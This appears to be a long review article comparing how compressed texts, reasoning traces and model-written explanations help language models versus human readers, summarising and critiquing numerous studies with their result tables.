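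Zhu and colleagues also paid university students to answer questions about ten long texts, using either the original or the BabelTele version. Each text had three four-option questions. The students' accuracy fell with BabelTele, while that of Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed high. The test was small and compared BabelTele only with the original text, so it does not show whether BabelTele helped students more than having no text at all.

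In a larger test of 214 questions, each of six models answered from texts that it or another model had compressed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models that wrote BabelTele.

| Model answering | Original text | Written by GPT-5.4 | Written by Claude | Written by Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 70.6 |
| Claude | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 76.6 |
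| Gemini | 97.2 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen | 94.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 70.1 |
| Kimi | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 68.7 |

Kimi did worse with its own BabelTele texts than with those from GPT-5.4 or Claude, and every other model did better than Kimi with Kimi's texts. This suggests that BabelTele is not a private code, since each model should then do best with its own texts. The results depend mostly on which model wrote the text, perhaps because some models leave out more of the information needed to answer the questions. GPT-5.4 compressed less than the others, which probably helped.

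Models may also have to reason more to use these texts. DeepSeek produced about five times as many reasoning tokens with Kimi's texts as with the originals, though GPT-5.4 produced only 7% more with Claude's. Students might also recover more than they did if they had unlimited time and a dictionary.

Unlike two-token prompts such as "Imentariesariesaryary", which contain nothing to learn, BabelTele contains much of the original's information in a form that people struggle to read. If the developer's program had turned her study note into something similar, she could ask a model to rewrite it in plain English.

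### What a demand for fluent English removes

Because the developer's program writes ordinary sentences, she might notice at once if the note turned into gibberish, but a prompt can be in English and still not tell a person what to do. Deng and colleagues repeated their search with the network limited at each step to the 20 tokens most likely to come next according to GPT-2. For rewriting reviews as positive, it found "I love my life (". On GPT-2-xl, prompts of this kind scored about 47, compared with 61 for the gibberish and 34 for no prompt, so the constraint removed about half of the search's gain. Someone who found "I love my life (" in front of a complaint about a restaurant would not know that they were supposed to rewrite the complaint.

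The evil twins gave a similar result. When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for improbable wording, the twins contained fewer strange tokens but usually matched the original prompt's effect less closely. They still matched it more closely than GPT-4's readable suggestion in 81% of cases.

Both works tested the more fluent prompts only on the model they came from, so they don't show whether other models share the remaining quirk. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) did move such prompts between models. They had a model write readable instructions about things like tone, persona or ritual, and rejected any that contained words related to the task. They then kept and varied the instructions that most raised a second model's accuracy. With the best instructions, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven tests of mathematics, medicine and other subjects, compared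 with 68.0% with prompts from a method that optimises instructions for the task and at most 60.1% with standard general-purpose prompts. The effect was much weaker on the smallest models.

Gibberish prompts did about as well as the readable ones on a set of difficult science questions. The gibberish included a little English specifying the answer format, so part of the gain may come from that instruction alone.

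These prompts mostly failed to transfer. On school mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% with prompts found for it. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8% with the same prompts and 53.2% with prompts found for it. A prompt in readable English can therefore depend on a quirk of one model, but here testing the prompts on other models would usually have revealed this. Fluent text can also have surface features that many models respond to and people don't.

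For recent models, there is good evidence that dense notation carries over and some evidence that irrelevant English does not. It is less certain whether arbitrary gibberish does. The commercial models that answered the evil twins are now several generations old. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) gives somewhat later evidence. Its search rewrote short passages as unreadable strings, choosing those that several models were most likely to translate back correctly. A wide range of open and commercial models then answered simple questions from the strings, keeping 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on another. Because the search used several models, this is a weaker test of transfer than the evil twins were.

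A developer who reads her own note before using it will catch gibberish and emojis. She may miss milder compression, such as a dropped article, an undefined abbreviation or two merged steps of an argument, because she already knows the subject. None of these experiments measured how dense a text can become before the density hurts students more than models.

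## Reasoning traces that teach models well and read badly

Dense notation can make a text suit models better than people, and rambling length may do the same. Many current models write a *reasoning trace* before they answer, which is intermediate text that can run to thousands of words, with false starts and repeated checks. Developers train smaller models on these traces, and the developer of the study note might be tempted to give them to students as worked solutions.

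### What people made of the best training material

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares how well different reasoning traces train small models with how people rate those traces. It uses CoTemp QA, a collection of puzzles about dates. Each puzzle lists facts about a person, some of them absurd, followed by a question about what else that person was doing at a certain time. According to one list, Thomas Wenski became an auxiliary bishop and a titular bishop on 24 June 1997, and President of Vietnam in 1999. The question is which other position he held while auxiliary bishop.

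The researchers prepared four kinds of trace. For the first, they had DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, answer the training questions, and kept the traces whose answers were right. In the trace for Wenski, R1 goes through the positions one by one, breaks off with "Wait a minute", and explains that all the others began on different dates. GPT-4o-mini then turned each R1 trace into a summary of under 100 words and, separately, into an explanation of the answer. A simple program wrote the fourth kind, which has only two sentences. One states how the two periods relate in time (here, "equal") and the other quotes the fact that contains the answer. The paper calls these two-sentence traces "correct traces" because the program's rules guarantee that both sentences are right.

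Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B) on each kind of trace, always followed by the right answer. On new questions, R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. The correct traces gave lower accuracy than R1 traces, summaries and explanations.

Twenty-five people rated each kind of trace. They all got the same five puzzles, with the facts, the model's answer and the trace, and rated statements about the trace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end they rated their workload, also from 1 to 5. The table gives the complete ratings from *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a longer companion paper by the same three researchers.

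| Statement or question | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It showed why the model gave this answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
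| It was consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1 traces came last on every row. They helped most for three of four model readers from two companies, so a developer who relied on the models would have picked the text that people found hardest to follow. Still, the R1 ratings are above the middle of the scale, so people mostly managed to follow these traces but disliked the effort it took.

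The reversal doesn't hold cleanly across all four kinds of trace. People rated the summaries almost exactly as high as the correct traces for understanding, yet the summaries trained the models better. With so few kinds, the result depends largely on the two extremes, which differ greatly in length. Length might explain most of the pattern, because a longer trace gives a model more to learn from and a person more to read.

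Some of the reporting is also inconsistent. The paper's introduction gives 125 participants in five groups, but its abstract and description of the experiment give 100 in four. A fifth group may have rated a set of deliberately wrong traces, but neither paper reports ratings for them. Both papers label the figures in the table as medians, but they are probably averages, because the median of 25 whole-number workload ratings would be a whole number. The difference in mental demand between R1 traces and explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), which is hard to reconcile with ratings of 4.65 and 2.92.

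### Ratings without a task

The more serious limit is that people in the study judged traces for questions whose answers they could already see and didn't have to solve anything, so the results don't directly measure whether the traces help people. In their trial of simplified texts, Guidroz and colleagues found that readers' confidence was a poor guide to their comprehension. People's judgments of these traces could also be a poor guide to their comprehension.

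The correct traces quote the fact that contains the answer without explaining why the other facts don't fit, yet people rated them 4.72 for having no major gaps. The R1 trace for Wenski does go through the other positions. It is tedious, but a student who had to solve a new puzzle alone might learn more from it than from two clean sentences.

One of the five explanations contains a mistake. The puzzle asks which positions Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he sat in Canada's House of Commons, and the correct trace gives two, Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. The explanation rules out the Senate position on the grounds that nobody could belong to both chambers. People still rated the five explanations 4.29 on average for consistency with the facts. They may have rated this one lower, but the average across all five doesn't reveal the mistake.

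The models also used the traces differently from the people. They trained on a large set of traces and then wrote their own before answering new questions, with no supplied trace to consult, so the experiment measured the model equivalent of learning. Training on long traces may teach a model to write more before it commits to an answer, and a person who reads five traces gets no equivalent benefit. The experiment also used only one type of puzzle and no model with more than 8 billion weights. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately from the traces they train on. The ratings support that advice if the aim is text that people find comfortable, but they don't show which trace would help people most with a task.

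### Training on traces that are wrong

The companion paper tests more directly what small models learn from a trace. Its wrong traces have the same two-sentence form as the correct ones and are still followed by the right answer, but they name the wrong type of question and quote the wrong fact. For Wenski, the wrong trace gives the relation as "overlap" and quotes the fact that he was auxiliary bishop, which only repeats the question.

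Bhambri and colleagues trained models on correct traces, wrong traces, or answers without traces. Besides CoTemp QA, they used questions people had typed into Bing (MARCO) and simple reasoning exercises from Facebook (bAbI). The table shows the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly.

| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
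| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

On the date puzzles, all three models did worse after training on the traces that people liked best than after training on answers alone. The two smallest models did better with wrong traces than with correct ones, but correct traces beat wrong ones in four of the seven rows. The researchers suggest that the models learned the layout of the traces rather than their content.

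If that is right, a gain from training on a text is poor evidence that the text is true, let alone that it would help a student. A student who trusted the incorrect trace would look for the answer in the wrong place. The companion paper, too, reports no test of what people learn from either kind of trace.

### Transfer utility, step by step

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied a use of traces that is closer to the study note, because the second model has the text in front of it. They wanted to know how well a small model can use a large model's reasoning, since developers may want inexpensive models to check or learn from expensive ones. Their measure, *transfer utility*, works as follows:

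1. A large model solves a problem and produces a trace that ends in the right answer.
2. A small model receives the problem and the first three sentences of the trace, continues from there and gives an answer.
3. The small model starts again with the first six sentences, then nine, and so on up to the whole trace.
4. The researchers record whether each answer is right, convert each stopping point to a percentage of the trace, and average over all problems.

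If μ(x) is the share of right answers when the small model has the first x% of the trace, and X is the set of portions from 2% to 100%, then

transfer utility = (1/|X|) Σ μ(x), summed over the portions x in X.

The published scores are also averaged over two small models. An invented example with four portions and one small model shows what the measure rewards. Large models P and Q both solve two problems, so they are equally accurate. The table shows whether the small model gets the answer right (1) or wrong (0) when given part of one of their traces.

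| Trace | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | All | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, problem 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| P, problem 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Q, problem 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Q, problem 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

P has a transfer utility of 0.625 and Q has 0.375. P's traces start helping the small model earlier, while Q's first trace doesn't help until the end, perhaps because Q skips steps that the small model can't work out itself.

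A trace could get a high score by stating the answer at the start, so the researchers added a *second-order* measure. This measure is high when the points at which the small model first succeeds are spread evenly over the trace and low when they bunch together.

### Twelve models and no people

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The small models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B.

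More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two rankings. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, with 81% of its answers right, but ranked eleventh of twelve in transfer utility. The next most accurate large models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were exceptions. Both got about 70% right, and they ranked first and third in transfer utility.

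The paper's margin of error for this correlation is narrow, from −0.42 to −0.36, but it comes from resampling traces from the same twelve models, so a different twelve could give a quite different figure. The choice of problems may also matter. One passage restricts the test to problems that all the large models solved, but the detailed method uses each model's own correct traces. If the scores follow the detailed method, less accurate models contribute mostly easier problems. A small model will also do better on those, which could by itself produce a negative correlation.

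Transfer utility correlates more strongly with trace length (0.68) than with accuracy. Traces averaged 686 tokens for Gemma-3-12B and 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B, which came second in transfer utility. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original, so length doesn't explain all of it. Within MATH and GPQA separately, the correlation was only about 0.4. Roytburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which wordiness increased people's mental load, so length, the best predictor of success with small models, could make a text worse for students. DeepSeek-R1, for example, ranks near the top for transfer utility, but Bhambri and colleagues' participants found its traces the most demanding.

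The ranking of the twelve models hardly changed with the reader. Rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B correlated at 0.90 on average, and rankings from larger readers, including Llama-3.3-70B, correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.74 to 0.93. The reader's model family had a modest effect. With Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, the four large models built on Qwen moved up by an average of two places on MATH, one on GPQA and half a place on LSAT.

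The models reading the traces may all share a quirk, such as an ability to pick out the useful lines from 5,000 tokens of hesitation, so this stability doesn't show that the measure captures how clear a trace is to people. No person used the traces or rated their clarity. The researchers write that legibility to models "could differ from human legibility" and leave the comparison with real users to future work.

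### Continuing a trace and checking it

The same paper also tests transfer across a smaller gap than the one between models and people. The researchers asked small models to judge whether each trace was correct, then compared the results with the transfer utility of the large model that wrote it. Some traces contained natural errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted an error into others.

On MATH, when Phi-3-Mini flagged a trace as wrong, it was right more often if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Llama-3.2-1B's results were mixed, because it caught a smaller share of the inserted errors in traces from models with high transfer utility.

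On GPQA, the relation disappeared. Phi-3-Mini's correlation for inserted errors fell from 0.77 to −0.09 once the researchers controlled for length, and no other combination of reader and error type gave a clear relation either. The researchers attribute this to the questions' dependence on scientific facts that a small model doesn't know and can't work out from the trace. The small models' judgments on GPQA were right only 51% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

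A text can help a small model continue an argument without helping it notice that the argument is wrong. A student with a worked solution often needs to do both. If the score does not reliably predict how well nearly the same small models do on a related task, it is an even weaker guide to what students can do with the text.

### Transfer as a training reward

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, go further and train a model to write traces that another model can use. In the usual method, a model attempts a problem and gets a reward if its final answer is right. Lee and colleagues also cut its trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a second, fixed model, the *receiver*, finish the problem. The reward for each attempt was

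R = 0.1 × (own answer right) + 1.0 × (receiver's answer right) + a reward for correct formatting,

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The receiver's success therefore counted ten times as much as the model's own.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others. The table shows the average accuracy of a single attempt and the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts.

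| Training | Single attempt | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 82.6 |
| Own answers only | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| With receiver Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0 | 84.2 |
| With receiver Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| With receiver Llama-3.2-3B | 74.0 | 82.0 |

The method did somewhat better than the usual one with a Qwen receiver but had no advantage with the Llama receiver. The gains with Qwen2.5-3B were larger on harder competition problems, where the most common answer was right 67.5% of the time on one set, up from 61.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between receivers mainly to their strength, and the Llama model may be worse at mathematics. Alternatively, a Qwen model's traces may be easier for another Qwen model to continue, as the family effect in Roytburg and colleagues' rankings would suggest.

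The paper describes the resulting reasoning as "interpretable" and is inspired by the idea that good reasoning is reasoning others can follow. But its main experiments measured only models' answers and did not test people. The evidence of transfer is also narrower than the name implies. To show that the trained traces had become more useful, the researchers gave them to Qwen2.5-3B, the same receiver that had supplied the reward. Qwen2.5-3B is therefore the source reader, and the training aimed to produce a gain on that model.

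The traces had a particularly large advantage when the receiver got only the first 10% to 30% of each trace. Lee and colleagues infer that the traces contain useful intermediate steps early on. But traces that merely reach the answer sooner would have the same effect, because the receiver could copy the answer. A student given such a trace would also get the question right but might be no better prepared for the next one.

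## Explanations of answers: what helps models, what people prefer, what helps people

The people who rated R1's traces never had to use them to answer a question. A more direct test is to ask someone a question, give them an explanation and then ask the same question again. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, using short explanations that language models had written for their own answers.

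### Answers before and after an explanation

The explanations came from an early GPT-3 and from two smaller models in Google's T5 family. Joshi and colleagues used questions from two datasets, StrategyQA and OBQA. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that take a few steps of reasoning from general knowledge, such as whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. OBQA has multiple-choice science questions. For each question, five paid workers gave an answer, read a model's explanation and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer each time.

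An explanation counts as *useful* if the majority was wrong before reading it and right afterwards. It is *not useful* if the majority was wrong afterwards, and *unsure* if the majority was right both times. The table shows the percentages for StrategyQA, with each model's own accuracy on the questions.

| Model that wrote the explanations | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
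| GPT-3 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 | 60.0 |
| T5-3B | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| T5-Large | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 | 67.0 |

On OBQA, 15.3% of all the explanations were useful and 54.9% were not.

"Not useful" covers both people whom the explanation misled and people who were wrong all along, and the published shares don't separate the two. Across the three models, people went from wrong to right on 17.8% of the StrategyQA questions, so their accuracy rose overall only if they went from right to wrong on fewer than 17.8%. Since 35% of the explanations were not useful, accuracy could even have fallen. The 17.8% may also overstate how much the explanations helped, because nobody answered twice without an explanation, and on a yes/no question anyone who changes a wrong answer gets it right.

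Some explanations clearly support the wrong answer. Asked whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, one model wrote that the two had recorded together and that Atkins was known as a good friend, but the right answer is no. Another explanation dates the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early. It still counts as useful because it led people to conclude correctly that Al Capone, born in 1888, could have read works from the period.

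Joshi and colleagues then checked whether two easily obtained measures could have predicted these results: whether the model had answered the question correctly itself, and how closely its explanation resembled one written by a person. Both were weak predictors. For the model's correctness, Theil's U, the fraction of the uncertainty about one classification that disappears once the other is known, was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OBQA. For resemblance, the scores were 0.041 and 0.055 on a different scale that also runs from 0 to 1.

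The paper calls the relation with the model's success "close to none", which is slightly too strong, because a U of 0.035 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.2 for two evenly split yes/no variables. Still, on both collections, T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models and had the largest share of explanations that were not useful.

### Explanations that give away the answer

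Whether an explanation helps the model that writes it is a separate question from whether it helps a model that reads it. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) studied the second question, using explanations that people had written for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The explanations came from an early collection called CoS-E and a more careful successor, ECQA. Workers who compared the two on 120 questions found helpful background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones.

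To see what a model gains from such texts, the researchers sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by whether they contained background knowledge and whether they gave away the answer. They gave the explanations to a small T5 model along with the questions. During training, the model had seen explanations for either 5% or 30% of the questions. The two right-hand columns show its accuracy.

| What the explanation contains | Example | Share of explanations | Trained with 5% | Trained with 30% |
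|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" | 4.8% | 59.9% | 73.6% |
| Background and answer | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" | 6.7% | 87.4% | 94.7% |
| Answer only | "discount shop retail shop" | 44.8% | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| Neither | "This word is most relevant" | 43.7% | 54.7% | 56.7% |

With no explanations in training or in the test, the model answered 57.0% of all the questions correctly. Background knowledge helped after enough training, though this result comes from only 59 explanations. Texts that merely name the answer helped far more. A developer who scores explanations by a reader model's success would therefore keep "discount shop retail shop", even though it teaches a person nothing.

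One remedy is to remove the model's answer from the explanation before testing. *LLM4Trust* (2026) describes a user study in which people judge how much one member of an online community trusts another. They answer each question both with and without a model's reasoning, but they don't see its final answer.

*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) compares people's ratings of explanations with how much the explanations helped a model. Two versions of GPT-2 wrote explanations for ECQA questions, and three of the researchers rated a sample. They judged the reasoning valid in 28.5% of cases for one version and 10.7% for the other. Training a classifier on the better-rated explanations raised its accuracy from 33.8% to 46.0%, while training it on the worse-rated ones raised it to 46.8%. The researchers suspect that the classifier benefited from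 stray words in invented details. For a question about how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artifacts, for example, the worse-rated version wrote the nonsensical sentence "a person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person", which mentions two feelings that could be answers.

All three works are dated because they used models older than ChatGPT. A current model would be unlikely to put the Harlem Renaissance in the 1600s.

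### Repeats with newer models

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, a 2025 paper, compares how much explanations written by people and by newer models help a model. The human explanations helped considerably more on sentence pairs from the e-SNLI dataset, while the model-written ones did on health questions. But the human explanations' advantage on e-SNLI may come largely from giving away the label. Kunz and colleagues cite earlier research in which a classifier could predict the right e-SNLI label from the explanation alone in 96.83% of cases.

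The most favourable recent result for people comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with different kinds of help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, compared with 55.5% for those who also saw explanations by experts and 72.5% for those who also saw explanations from a language model. This last group followed 89.2% of the right answers and overruled 47.5% of the wrong ones. Participants also rated the language model's explanations highest, so ratings and success agreed here.

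Harder questions give a less clear result. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems from India's entrance exam for engineering colleges, chosen so that the participants, who were high-school graduates, could follow them but probably not solve them. Each person saw eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was right. Five groups of 25 people got different texts with the answers. The table gives percentages, and the middle column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

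| Text with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| R1's full trace | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| Summary of the trace | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and explanations persuade people without informing them. That describes the one-sided explanation fairly well, but it describes the full trace less well, since the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. With 200 judgments per group, none of the differences in the last column is large enough to rule out chance.

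Participants found the traces and summaries the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, but the group with full traces tied for the most correct judgments. The ratings in the previous section, which came partly from the same researchers, are therefore weaker evidence against R1's traces. People may dislike a long trace and still use it about as well as a tidy explanation.

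Explanations can also raise people's confidence while hardly improving their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people learn to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that rules out the most possibilities. Several language models wrote explanations of this strategy, and three models scored them for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Participants learned with these explanations, with short ones by experts, or from examples alone. They were then tested on new circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through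 ordered lists.

The model-written explanations gave no advantage over learning from examples alone. The experts' short explanations helped, but only for people who had done better at the start. The researchers call the results exploratory and suspect that the model-written explanations were too complex for the task.

The model judges also gave low scores to explanations from the team's earlier work, which followed hand-written templates. The judges found that these explanations lacked context and depth, although they had taught people to win a game and to rediscover a sorting method. Some high-scoring explanations for the circuits contained a critical error, and human experts had to remove them before the trial. But these scores were ratings, and a model's success after reading the explanations might have predicted the result better.

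### Explanations that lead models to agree

The strongest counterevidence comes from *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026), which reports that people prefer the explanations that lead different models to the same answer. If this holds generally, a developer could use agreement between models to choose texts for people.

The explanations were reasoning traces from five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, at least three of them from the Qwen family. The models did 100 examples of each of two tasks: calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, and working out an instruction from five examples of its results. The researchers took one model's trace, had another program delete any statement of the answer, and put the rest where a second model's own trace would normally go. *Consistency* is how often two models then give the same answer.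 On the clinical task, it rose from 25% with no trace to up to 66%.

They also built combined traces by having two models each propose short continuations and a third pick the one it scored as least surprising, repeating this until the trace was complete. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then judged four kinds of trace on clinical problems. Each person saw five problems, rated the traces from 1 to 5 for clarity and other qualities, and ranked them by how easy they were to understand. The table compares the clarity ratings with the five models' average accuracy when given each kind of trace.

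| Trace | Models' accuracy | Clarity, relative to GPT-OSS's trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | +1.16 |
| QwQ and DAPO, chosen by GPT-OSS | 40% | +1.58 |
| QwQ and GPT-OSS, chosen by DAPO | 38% | +0.31 |

Pal and colleagues plot the ratings against consistency and accuracy. They describe both correlations as positive and consistency as the stronger predictor, but they give no coefficients. Any coefficient would rest on four points, and two random rankings of four things match perfectly one time in 24. The four points are also not independent, because they all came from the same three models. The researchers advise caution for this reason.

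The accuracy column matters more for the developer, because she scores her note by whether models get questions right. The four traces differ by only 2 points in accuracy, and the one that people found least clear came second. She would have learned almost nothing from her method about which trace people preferred.

The study also measured people's preferences rather than whether the traces helped them. The researchers explain that many participants lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations, so nobody used a trace to solve a problem. Someone who can't calculate the value will also struggle to notice a wrong formula in a clear trace.

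Models can also agree on wrong answers. Two models can't both be right more often than they are right on average, and average accuracy on the clinical task never exceeded 41%. When consistency reached 66%, more than a third of the agreements must therefore have been on wrong answers. A poor trace can also lower a good model's accuracy. GPT-OSS got 45% right with no trace and 24% with one from the smallest model.

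Training also raised consistency without always raising accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on the clinical task, rewarding correct answers, and passed their new traces to the five others. With one model's traces, consistency rose from 11% to 39% while accuracy went from 30% to 29%. With the other's, consistency rose to 46% and accuracy to 44%. Pal and colleagues think consistency has some bearing on whether explanations work for people, but they warn that this may not hold if models share a bias towards a particular explanation.

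### When the score becomes the target

Even if a larger study found a strong correlation between models' gains and people's, the correlation could be much weaker for texts that come from a search. To see how much weaker, write a text's gain on a model as *C* + *Q*, where *C* comes from usable content and *Q* from quirks. If *C* and *Q* vary independently from text to text, with standard deviations σ_C and σ_Q, the correlation between the whole gain and the usable part is

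σ_C / √(σ_C² + σ_Q²).

If both are also normally distributed, the expected share of an above-average gain that comes from content is the square of this.

Notes by different teachers differ a good deal in content. If σ_C is 3 questions and σ_Q is 1 (invented values), the correlation is 0.95, and content explains 90% of an unusually large gain. The developer's rewrites all started from one teacher's note, so they may differ less in content and more in wording that happens to suit model A. If σ_C is 1 and σ_Q is 2, the correlation falls to 0.45, and content explains only 20% of such a gain. Only about two of the 11 extra questions that A got right with the rewritten note would then reflect something students could use.

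Joshi and colleagues ran a small experiment of the kind that could settle this, in which they trained a model on a reader model's success and then tested people. After reading a useful explanation of a question, people did better on related questions, such as whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. They often did worse after reading an explanation that was not useful. The researchers therefore had a small T5 model answer the related questions with and without the explanation. Each question scored −1 if the model was wrong with the explanation, 0 if it was right both times and 1 if it was right only with the explanation. The explanation's score was the most common value.

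This score predicted usefulness to people much better than the other inexpensive measures did. Its Theil's U was 0.227, compared with 0.035 for the writing model's own success. By the same rough conversion as before, 0.227 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. For ordinary explanations, then, a reader model's success helped predict whether an explanation was useful to people.

Training T5-Large to write explanations with higher scores brought a much smaller benefit. The share that was useful to people rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, a difference of about nine of some 460 questions, which could be chance. The share that was not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The training raised the average score only from −0.32 to −0.26, as measured with a reader model from the same family as the writer. People's results improved slightly along with the score, but the experiment had no second reader model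 and never produced a large gain on a model, as the developer's rewritten note did.

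## Which passages matter and which questions are hard: models compared with people

Each explanation in these experiments answered one question. A study note covers a whole topic, so its writer also has to decide which points deserve space and where students are likely to get stuck. The developer's program settles both by keeping whatever raises model A's score. Several experiments compare models with people on these two judgments. None measures a gain, but they give some idea of how far people share the judgments that models have in common.

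### What readers highlight

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, used records from a website where people highlight passages of web pages for their own purposes, such as remembering or quoting them. The records cover 120 documents and 2,523 sets of highlights, each made by one reader in one document. Nobody told the readers what to look for, and by default the website did not show them other people's highlights while they read. The researchers gave the same documents to 18 models from 11 companies and asked each model to rank all the sentences by importance.

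Both researchers work for the company Glasp, and one runs the highlighting website. A company that collects people's highlights has some reason to welcome the finding that models can't replace them. In the paper's favour, the researchers specified most of their tests in advance and list several of their earlier claims that turned out to be wrong.

The researchers compared selections of a fifth of each document's sentences. For the median document, which has 70 sentences, a model's selection is its top 14. If a reader had highlighted more than 14, the researchers drew 14 of them at random. They left out readers who had highlighted fewer.

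Counting shared sentences isn't enough, because readers tend to highlight long sentences near the start, and two people with only that habit in common would still overlap. The researchers therefore replaced the sentences in each set at random with others of similar length and position, and counted how many the scrambled sets shared. If A and B are the two sets, A′ and B′ the scrambled versions and *b* the number of sentences in each, then

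excess agreement = (|A ∩ B| − average |A′ ∩ B′|) / *b*.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, for example, shared 8.7 of 14 sentences, and their scrambled sets shared 5.9. The difference of 2.8 sentences, divided by 14, gives 0.20. Two readers shared 4.1 sentences and their scrambled sets shared 3.5, a difference of 0.6, which gives 0.04. As a check, the researchers paired randomly chosen sets with the other sets, and the result was always within 0.006 of zero.

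| Pair | Excess agreement | Extra sentences shared, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 | 0.6 |
| Two small models (median) | 0.041 | 0.6 |
| Two of the 18 models (median) | 0.093 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, asked twice | 0.101 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 | 2.8 |
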